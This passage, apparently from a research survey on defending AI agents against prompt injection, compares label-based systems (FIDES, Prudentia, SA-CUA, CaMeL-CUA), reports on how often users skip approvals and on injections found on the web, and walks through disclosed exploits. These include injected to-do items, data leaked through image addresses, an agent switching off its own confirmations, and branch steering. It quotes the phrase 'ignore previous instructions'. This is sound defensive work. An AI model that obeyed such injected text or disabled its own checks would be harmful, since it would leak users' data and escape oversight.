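| GPT-4o | 59.4; 28.0% | 39.4; 38.4% | 7.8; 50.3% | 23.8; 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 48.2; 24.3% | 32.4; 35.5% | 18.8; 50.1% | 16.4; 59.1% |
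| o4-mini | 48.6; 32.8% | 34.6; 42.5% | 36.8; 53.2% | 19.2; 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 52.0; 35.1% | 40.4; 43.4% | 41.3; 57.1% | 7.3; 72.7% |

Labels alone cut the load by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Many of the actions that a cautious agent would have asked about followed from the user's own words, and the program could use the labels to identify them.

Kolluri and colleagues' main comparison covers o3-mini and o4-mini. With o4-mini, Prudentia cut the number of human decisions by a factor of 1.9 compared with FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2%, compared with 75.7%). With GPT-5, the reduction was more than fivefold, and Prudentia completed 72.7% of tasks without a human decision, about as many as the ordinary agent completed with unlimited approvals (72.3%).

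That result contradicts the strong form of the symmetry claim, at least for approval. The user stopped approving actions, the agent did as much work as before, and the policies still kept untrusted text from determining which consequential actions the agent took.

The benefit depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed three times as many human decisions as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without help. FIDES needed fewer decisions partly because it completed only 56.3% of tasks in total, so it had fewer successful runs that could require approval.

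Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia under attack on WASP, a set of 84 cases on copies of GitLab and Reddit. In each case, the user asks the agent to comment on or react to a post that contains an injection. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15 to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. The ordinary agent also needed one to four approvals per task on average. No attack diverted Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. With every model, it completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, partly because the injections could not distract it.

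WASP is an easy test for this design, because an agent can upvote a post without reading it. Kolluri and colleagues say FIDES should do about as well. The result shows that approvals are unnecessary when the user's request already specifies what to do, but it is not evidence about tasks in which the agent has to learn what to do from the post.

Prudentia also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, it cost 4 to 6 cents per AgentDojo task, depending on the workplace, compared with 1.5 to 3 cents for FIDES and about 1 cent or less for an agent with labels alone. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost.

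### One endorsement or ten approvals

Kolluri and colleagues illustrate endorsement with an email that contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the planner opens the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions. If the user endorses the email, that single decision lets the planner read it as trusted text and carry out all ten items alone.

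Now suppose a stranger has added an eleventh item, "forward the signed contracts to this address". Without endorsement, the user gets eleven approval requests, including one to send contracts to an unknown address. With endorsement, the program treats the eleventh item as trusted along with the rest, and the agent forwards the contracts without asking.

The policy about who may read the contracts might not stop this either. In the AgentDojo tests, the agent could send an email if the recipient was allowed to read the contents or if the decision came from a trusted context. The second condition exists because users sometimes want to show a document to someone new. Endorsement makes the context trusted, so the attacker's request also meets that condition. A stricter setting that requires both conditions would block the email, but it would also block the user's own request to send a document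 to a new contact.

The symmetry claim therefore holds for the endorsed email, as it does when a user tells an agent to follow a file. The damage is limited in one respect, because the endorsement covers only one message and the program still hides the rest of the inbox.

Whether one endorsement is less safe than ten approvals depends on how people make each decision. Let m be the probability that a user endorses the email without noticing the injected item, and a the probability that the user approves a single harmful action. If the attack needs h harmful actions and the user's decisions are independent, it succeeds with probability m with one endorsement and aʰ with separate approvals. If m and a are both 0.5 and the attack needs three actions, it succeeds 50% of the time with one endorsement and 12.5% of the time with separate approvals.

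But if a is 0.86, the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, three separate approvals would let the attack through 64% of the time (0.86³). Endorsement would then be safer for any user who misses fewer than 64% of injected lists. The decisions are probably not independent, since a user who approves the first harmful step may well approve the rest, and this would let the attack through separate approvals even more often.

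Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would stop any action that came from an injection, and they did not measure m or a. Endorsement requests are also hard to judge, because the user has to spot a problem in the text before the agent has proposed any action. If the injected item is in white text on a white background, the user will miss it unless the request shows the text exactly as the model will receive it.

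### Letting outside text choose from a menu

FIDES lets an email affect the agent's next step in a more limited way. Suppose the user asks the agent to check the last three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner sends the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about whether the emails contain a meeting request. A single "yes" is very unlikely to carry an instruction, so the policy can let the planner read the answer and still act. If the answer is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the date and participants, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. A stranger's email can then affect only whether an event appears and what it contains.

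Costa and colleagues suggest that the planner could also offer a short menu of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. An attacker who controls the answer can choose from the menu but can't add to it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, likewise lets untrusted data determine which branch of a plan the agents follow but not create a new one.

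An attacker can still do harm by steering an agent between branches already in its plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) demonstrates such "branch steering" attacks on CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. For instance, a fake button can mislead the model that interprets the screen, so the agent follows a dangerous branch that its own planner wrote. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, a defence that fixes in advance what each branch may do, such as which websites it may contact. COBRA doesn't stop an attacker from choosing the branch, but it limits what that branch can do.

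The danger of branch steering depends on how many actions the plan includes. A request to add meetings to a calendar needs one yes-or-no question. A planner told to "take whatever action is needed" would have to include replying, forwarding, paying and deleting to be of much use, and an attacker can select any action it includes. Greater discretion can therefore increase exposure even when the labels are right and the software works as designed, although the attacker is still limited to the actions in the plan.

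Limiting the type of an answer has a similar weakness. A program can require the quarantined model to return only an email address, but an attacker's address is also a valid email address.

### Checking values against independent sources

Seip and colleagues designed SA-CUA to deal with this problem. Their agent works from screenshots, in which a stranger's post and the application's own buttons appear in the same image. By default, SA-CUA blacks out the whole screen for the planner and uncovers only the regions its rules identify as trusted, such as menus and toolbars. The quarantined model can read everything, but it can return only values of a predefined type, such as a date, a package name or an email address.

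SA-CUA must endorse such a value, without asking the user, before the planner can read it or use it in a consequential action. A component that never receives the value works out what it should be from a trusted source, such as the user's request, the user's contacts, the planner's own knowledge or an approved website. An ordinary program then compares the two values. An attacker can make the comparison fail, but cannot argue that a different value is correct.

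In one test, the user asked the agent to install a text-editor plugin from a link in a Reddit thread. The link pointed to an account called "tpepe", but the plugin's real author is "tpope". The link conflicted with the planner's own knowledge, a GitHub search confirmed the real account, and the agent installed the genuine plugin. In another test, the user wanted to send a sales report to a colleague, Lisa Wong, and the inbox contained messages from her and an impostor. SA-CUA took her address from the contact list and uncovered only the messages from that address.

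Requests like these leave a detail open, and the attacker controls the page where the agent looks for it. The attacker still can't fill in the detail, because there is a second source that the attacker doesn't control. The agent therefore has discretion without the usual exposure to prompt injection.

Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with CaMeL-CUA and an unprotected agent. The table gives the share of tasks completed with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner.

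| Tasks | Unprotected | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comment on a post or react to it, under attack (42) | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| Follow steps mixed with an injection (65) | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| Use a value the attacker tries to replace (78) | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary desktop tasks, no attack (36) | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Ordinary website tasks, no attack (99) | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

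No attack succeeded against either protected agent. SA-CUA's 86.2% in the second row is close to the unprotected agent's rate and far above CaMeL-CUA's 18.5%. One reason for the gap between the protected agents is that CaMeL-CUA writes its plan before it has any information about the screen. But Seip and colleagues adapted CaMeL-CUA to their own test environment, and some of its failures were ordinary mistakes, such as trying to click a link that was not clickable, so the gap overstates the difference between the two approaches to security.

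They also ran a version of SA-CUA without endorsement, in which the planner could read the quarantined model's typed answers directly and click on hidden regions. Three attacks succeeded in the 78 tasks with a replaced value, and one in the 65 tasks with mixed steps. Hiding the injected text therefore stopped most attacks, and endorsement stopped the few that succeeded by using a plausible value.

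The attacks were not tailored to SA-CUA's reference sources. Some tasks would have been impossible without trusting GitHub, so Seip and colleagues treated it as a trusted reference even though anyone can publish there. An attacker who got a malicious project to the top of GitHub's search results might pass the check.

SA-CUA also returns the broadest requests to the user. In the tests, it flagged every such request, and the researchers replaced each one with a more detailed version. No attacks succeeded, but the tests did not cover what would happen if SA-CUA had accepted the vague versions.

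### Tasks with no second source

SA-CUA did much worse on ordinary tasks, completing little more than half as many as the unprotected agent. Many of these tasks require the agent to act on information it can't verify elsewhere.

In one task, the user asked the agent to send 100 dollars to a supermarket, using the correct account number. The number appeared only on an untrusted page, so SA-CUA had nothing to compare it with and could not pay. The unprotected agent completed the payment. Seip and colleagues conclude that no system can complete such a task safely, because the user is asking the agent to rely on a value that an attacker could have written.

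The bill in a file raises the same difficulty. SA-CUA could pay it if the supplier's account number were also in the user's contacts or on the supplier's own website. If a new supplier's number is in neither place, someone has to decide whether to trust the bill. In a similar example from Seip and colleagues, a user wants the agent to find and buy a laptop that meets a certain condition, but the seller's description is the only source of information about whether it does.

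SA-CUA's planner also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent on successful tasks, which cost about 4 times as much when the model's provider charged less for repeated text. Much of the increase came from a long set of instructions on how to query and endorse values. Training might make those instructions unnecessary.

### Wrong labels and incomplete policies

All these guarantees depend on accurate labels, and the experiments made labelling easier than it would be in practice. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, so the labels matched the attacks perfectly. A company deploying such a system doesn't know in advance where attackers will write. It can verify some senders' addresses, but it may have to guess who can edit a shared document or who has already read an email.

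Costa and colleagues mention that a company might relabel a document as trusted after a filter finds no injection in it. The labels would then be only as reliable as the filter, and adaptive attacks often got past the filters in AutoDojo.

Seip and colleagues tested their labelling on 160 hand-labelled screens. SA-CUA left none of the untrusted free text visible to the planner, but it also hid 62 to 77% of the trusted content, depending on which model wrote the rules. An alternative method hid only what a model identified as untrusted, and it missed 37 to 44% of the untrusted free text on web pages. When the researchers applied SA-CUA's rules for one kind of page to another kind of page from the same site, 4.8% of the untrusted free text became visible.

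A policy can also fail to cover some kinds of harm. SA-CUA doesn't track who may read the data it handles, so it could publish private information in a public post. FIDES does track this, but an attacker who can observe the agent's actions might still infer something about private data from them. Both systems assume tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, so neither protects against a malicious tool.

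Labels also don't catch the agent's own mistakes. If the planner misunderstands a trusted request and decides to delete the wrong folder, the policy allows the deletion because the decision came from a trusted context. Kolluri and colleagues therefore say that labels can replace human approval only as a defence against attackers. A user who turns approval off because of the labels also loses the chance to stop the agent's mistakes.

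## How latitude is granted in use, and what attacks have been seen

Many people already let coding agents act without approval, but without the labels that make this safer in FIDES or Prudentia. There is much less evidence of real attacks. Most injections found on the public web are crude and do little harm, but several disclosed flaws show that a serious attack is possible with only the access users ordinarily grant.

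### Standing permissions in Claude Code

In its August article on auto mode, Anthropic published these figures for Claude Code, the first of them dated June 2026:

| Measure | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever started bypassPermissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that began in bypassPermissions | 25% |

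How much latitude a rule grants depends on the command it names. A rule that lets the agent run a project's tests grants little, but one that allows any command beginning with "python" permits almost everything, because a Python script can delete files or send data. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% with rules for interpreters such as Python. If those are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had in effect stopped requiring approval. If they are shares of users who had written rules, about 24% of all users had done so. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

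The 62% is harder to interpret because it groups people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command with people who never receive a prompt. The 25% is the clearest measure of approval switched off altogether, but it counts sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it.

Auto mode suspends the broadest rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again as soon as the user changes mode. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to take such an action has to run it by hand or leave auto mode. A careful user who switches to Manual mode to do this may expect to approve each step, but an old rule allowing Python would let the agent run any script without asking.

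More experienced users also grant more latitude. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users may have learned to trust the agent, or the people who kept using it may have been more trusting from the start.

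### Figures from other developers

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users had rules allowing every command beginning with "python". One person had allowed the agent to start a second copy of Codex with all checks off. These users work at an AI company, so they probably knew the risk. The paper attributes the broad rules to friction, since Codex's default mode stopped for routine network requests and simple scripts.

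To address this, OpenAI moved the decision to a reviewing model in a mode called Auto-review. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran without review because they stayed inside Codex's sandbox, a part of the computer that the operating system walls off from the rest. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and rejected seven. After four of those rejections, the agent found another way to continue, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. By April 2026, most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed inside OpenAI came from sessions in this mode.

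People may also approve the prompts they still get without reading them closely. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands put to them, but they were not protecting their own projects. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers about their own practices, and 130 of 203 respondents (64%) said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Developers who reviewed code carefully were no more careful in general about approving actions. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy were more likely to approve actions without close review.

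That last result matters because if the people who grant the most discretion also check the least, multiplying the averages for all users would understate the expected loss. But the survey relies on self-reported habits and can't establish whether autonomy makes people less careful.

Some users instead limit where an agent can act. Several of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed wanted an agent to stay within a particular file or folder, and some gave it more freedom inside a sandbox but required approval for anything outside it. They also looked more closely at requests that seemed risky or unexpected, but an injection disguised as a routine step would not get that extra scrutiny.

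### Defaults in other coding agents

Default protection varies widely between agents. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents. The table covers seven of them, and Claude Code's newer default comes from the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*.

| Agent | What runs without a person's approval by default | Isolation from the rest of the computer |
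| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | Reading, and edits and commands inside the project folder, with no network access | Operating-system sandbox |
| Claude Code | Whatever auto mode allows | Sandbox available, but the user must turn it on |
| Gemini CLI | Very little, since it asks about each tool call | Sandbox available |
| Mistral Vibe | Read-only commands, such as listing files | None |
| OpenCode | Nearly everything inside the project folder | None |
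| Hermes | Commands that match none of its patterns for dangerous ones | None when it runs locally |
| Pi | Every call to a built-in tool | None unless the user adds it |

Cursor, which the study did not cover, also relies on automated review. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Newly documented features* (2026), its documentation named Auto-review as the default in June and described the classifier as a best-effort guardrail, not a hard security boundary. Cursor's *Run Modes* says that calls on the user's list run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible, and the classifier reviews the rest.

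Codex and Pi both run most actions without asking the user, so counting approval prompts alone would miss a difference in what an injected command can do. Codex's designers compensated for fewer approvals by limiting what the agent can reach, but Pi's designers did not. In Codex's default mode, the sandbox has no network access, so an injected command to upload a project file would fail. In Pi, the same command would run with all of the user's permissions.

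Pi's developers defend the choice in their documentation, arguing that a partial sandbox would be "easy to misunderstand as a security boundary" and that users who need isolation should add a real one. Zhu and colleagues' tests give this some support, because several restrictions in coding agents blocked less than their names would lead users to expect. But the argument is weak for users who never add isolation, and even an imperfect restriction stopped about half of the harmful effects in some of those tests.

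### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from May and June 2026 and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. If approval protects users, we would expect the manually approved sessions to have the lower rate.

To get these figures, Anthropic had a model grade each flagged session from 0 to 10 on two scales, one for how severe the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, the threshold for "serious", and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The gap between the two modes appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

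Auto mode was not yet the default, so users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have kept manual approval. Measuring harm as a share of flagged sessions, rather than of all sessions, causes a separate problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode has 10,000 sessions, 20 of which contain serious harm, and that the safety systems flag all 20. If the systems flag 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions in total, the harmful share is 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, although the two modes are equally safe. This could happen if the systems also flagged sessions in which the classifier blocked a dangerous action the agent attempted. Those sessions would add to the auto mode total without adding any harm.

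Using a model as the grader matters less if it makes the same errors in both groups, but its errors may differ because the records do. In a manual session, the user has approved the harmful action at a prompt, and the grader has to classify whether that approval counts as a request. A grader that usually did not count approval as a request would record more unrequested harm in manual sessions.

The greatest limitation for prompt injection is that Anthropic did not separate attacks from an agent's own mistakes, which probably account for most of the harm. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company, and none involved an attacker. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode could be better than tired users at catching such errors and still be worse at catching a well-disguised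 injection, or the reverse.

### Injections on the public web

An agent's settings matter only if it meets an injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) gives the best estimate of how often that happens on the web. The team searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 web crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". Fewer than half of the matches were real injections. Many of the others were articles and tutorials about prompt injection, which were also the main source of false alarms in a similar search by Google.

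The paper's headline figure of 15,387 injections combines 12,075 from the crawl with 3,312 that the team found through two search engines for internet-connected machines. The injections from the crawl were on 9,676 pages, about one in every 124,000 crawled, across only 285 websites.

Most were not attempts to make an agent harm its user. The table gives their apparent aims, and some injections had more than one.

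| Apparent aim | Injections |
| --- | --- |
| Disrupt or corrupt an AI system's output | 8,894 |
| Keep AI systems from reusing the content | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The most common one was a request for random numbers. The first row also includes 157 injections meant to run a harmful command, such as deleting a database. These and the 13 attempts to steal data make up about 1% of the total.

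Website owners placed 81% of the injections found in the crawl, often to interfere with programs that copy their content. Less than 2% were in comments and other text from visitors. Most experiments test a different threat, in which a stranger puts a poisoned email or forum post in an inbox or on a page that the user has some reason to trust.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They took 100 different injections and had 13 models summarise the pages containing them, in four formats, for 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% when the page was given as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden, and 8% for small models reading plain text. In six runs, the model warned about the injection but still followed it.

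These models had no tools, so following an injection usually meant something like switching to German. The test measures obedience (q) to typical injections but doesn't count how many would have caused harm.

By a rough calculation, an agent would rarely encounter a harmful injection on ordinary web pages. Even if all 170 injections aimed at theft or commands had come from the crawl, the agent would find one about every 7 million pages. If it obeyed 1.6% of them, one would succeed about every 450 million pages.

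The true risk could be far higher. The search could find only known English phrases, so it would miss a doctored bill like AutoDojo's, which contains none. A website can also show an injection to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else. The crawl contains no private email and little social media, where an attacker can choose the target. The 450 million figure is therefore a very poor guide to the risk for a user whose agent reads an inbox.

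Attackers' methods seem to be changing as well. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as finding few advanced attacks, which suggested that attackers "have yet not productionized this research at scale". One of the cruder attacks was an instruction for the reader's AI to email the contents of a password file. But Khodayari and colleagues note that Google counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. By August, criminals had begun to develop tools for attacking agents this way, according to Underhill's (2026) *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

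### Three disclosed flaws

Disclosed flaws show more about latitude than the crawl does, because the researchers who found them recorded what each agent was allowed to do. Researchers demonstrated the following three flaws in 2025, and none is known to have harmed a user.

In May, the security company Invariant Labs disclosed a problem with the GitHub connector. A stranger posted a bug report on a public project, with an injection in the text. When the project's owner asked an agent to deal with the open reports, the agent read the injection, collected information from the owner's private projects and published it in the public one. Willison later used this case to illustrate his lethal trifecta.

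The harm occurred because the agent's login covered all of the owner's projects, although the task concerned only one. If the login had been limited to the public project, the agent would have had nothing private to publish. A narrower request might not have helped, since asking about that one bug report would have sent the agent straight to the injection.

In June, Microsoft fixed a flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office documents and email. In the attack, an outsider sent the user an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the user later asked an ordinary work question, the assistant retrieved the email along with internal documents. The injected instructions led it to put private information into the address of an image, and loading the image sent the information out.

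The assistant's reach explains this case, because it could combine a stranger's text with private files and had a way to send data out. Discretion and skipped confirmations played no part, since the user had not asked for any action. Excluding outsiders' email from the assistant's searches would have prevented the attack, but that choice belongs to Microsoft or a company's administrators rather than the user. Copilot already blocked images from unapproved addresses, but the attack bypassed that rule by routing the request through approved Microsoft addresses.

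The third flaw, CVE-2025-53773, was that GitHub Copilot's coding agent could edit files in the project folder without asking, including the file with the setting that turned off confirmation for everything else. An injection could make the agent change that setting and then run any command. Rehberger, who reported the attack on auto mode a year later, was among those who found the flaw. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025.

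Permission to edit project files can be broader than it appears if it lets an agent change its own settings. An attacker can then have the agent expand its own permissions and use all of them. Requiring approval for changes to the agent's settings would have prevented this while still allowing all other edits without approval.

Other developers now guard against the same problem. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex keeps its own configuration folder read-only even inside a project it may edit. At startup, Hermes reads the switch that turns off its checks and doesn't read it again, so that injected text can't change it later. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a project's files can't start a Claude Code session in auto mode or with checks off.

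*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's browser extension and an agent's stored memory. In December, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had been sending visiting agents prompts that asked for local data and their operating instructions. The company was doing this to prevent abuse of its services, and it agreed to stop. An agent could disclose only what it had access to, so one that could read only a folder of public code had little to give away, while one with access to the user's whole computer might have sent passwords.

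### Attacks that leave no record

Lists of incidents leave out attacks that failed and attacks that nobody noticed. Failed attacks would show which settings worked, but if an agent ignores an injection or a sandbox blocks the resulting command, the user has nothing to report. Successful attacks can also go unnoticed. In Khodayari and colleagues' combined data, 87% of injections were invisible to a person viewing the page, and an agent that completes the user's task along with the attacker's gives the user little reason to look.

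The available data don't include how often agents with each setting encountered an injection, and incident counts are hard to interpret without that kind of baseline. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them (28%) users had let actions run without approval. Since 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with checks off, a similar share of the reports would be expected even if the setting made no difference. The comparison can't establish whether the setting is dangerous or harmless, because the two figures come from different agents and periods, and the reports are mostly about mistakes rather than attacks.

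Developers could collect better data on how often agents obey injections. Claude Code's scanner already checks what the agent reads for injections, and comparing the number of warnings with the number of harmful actions that followed would give a rough estimate. But Anthropic describes the scanner as part of auto mode, so there may be no logged warnings for the quarter of sessions that begin with checks off, where an obeyed injection would do the most damage.
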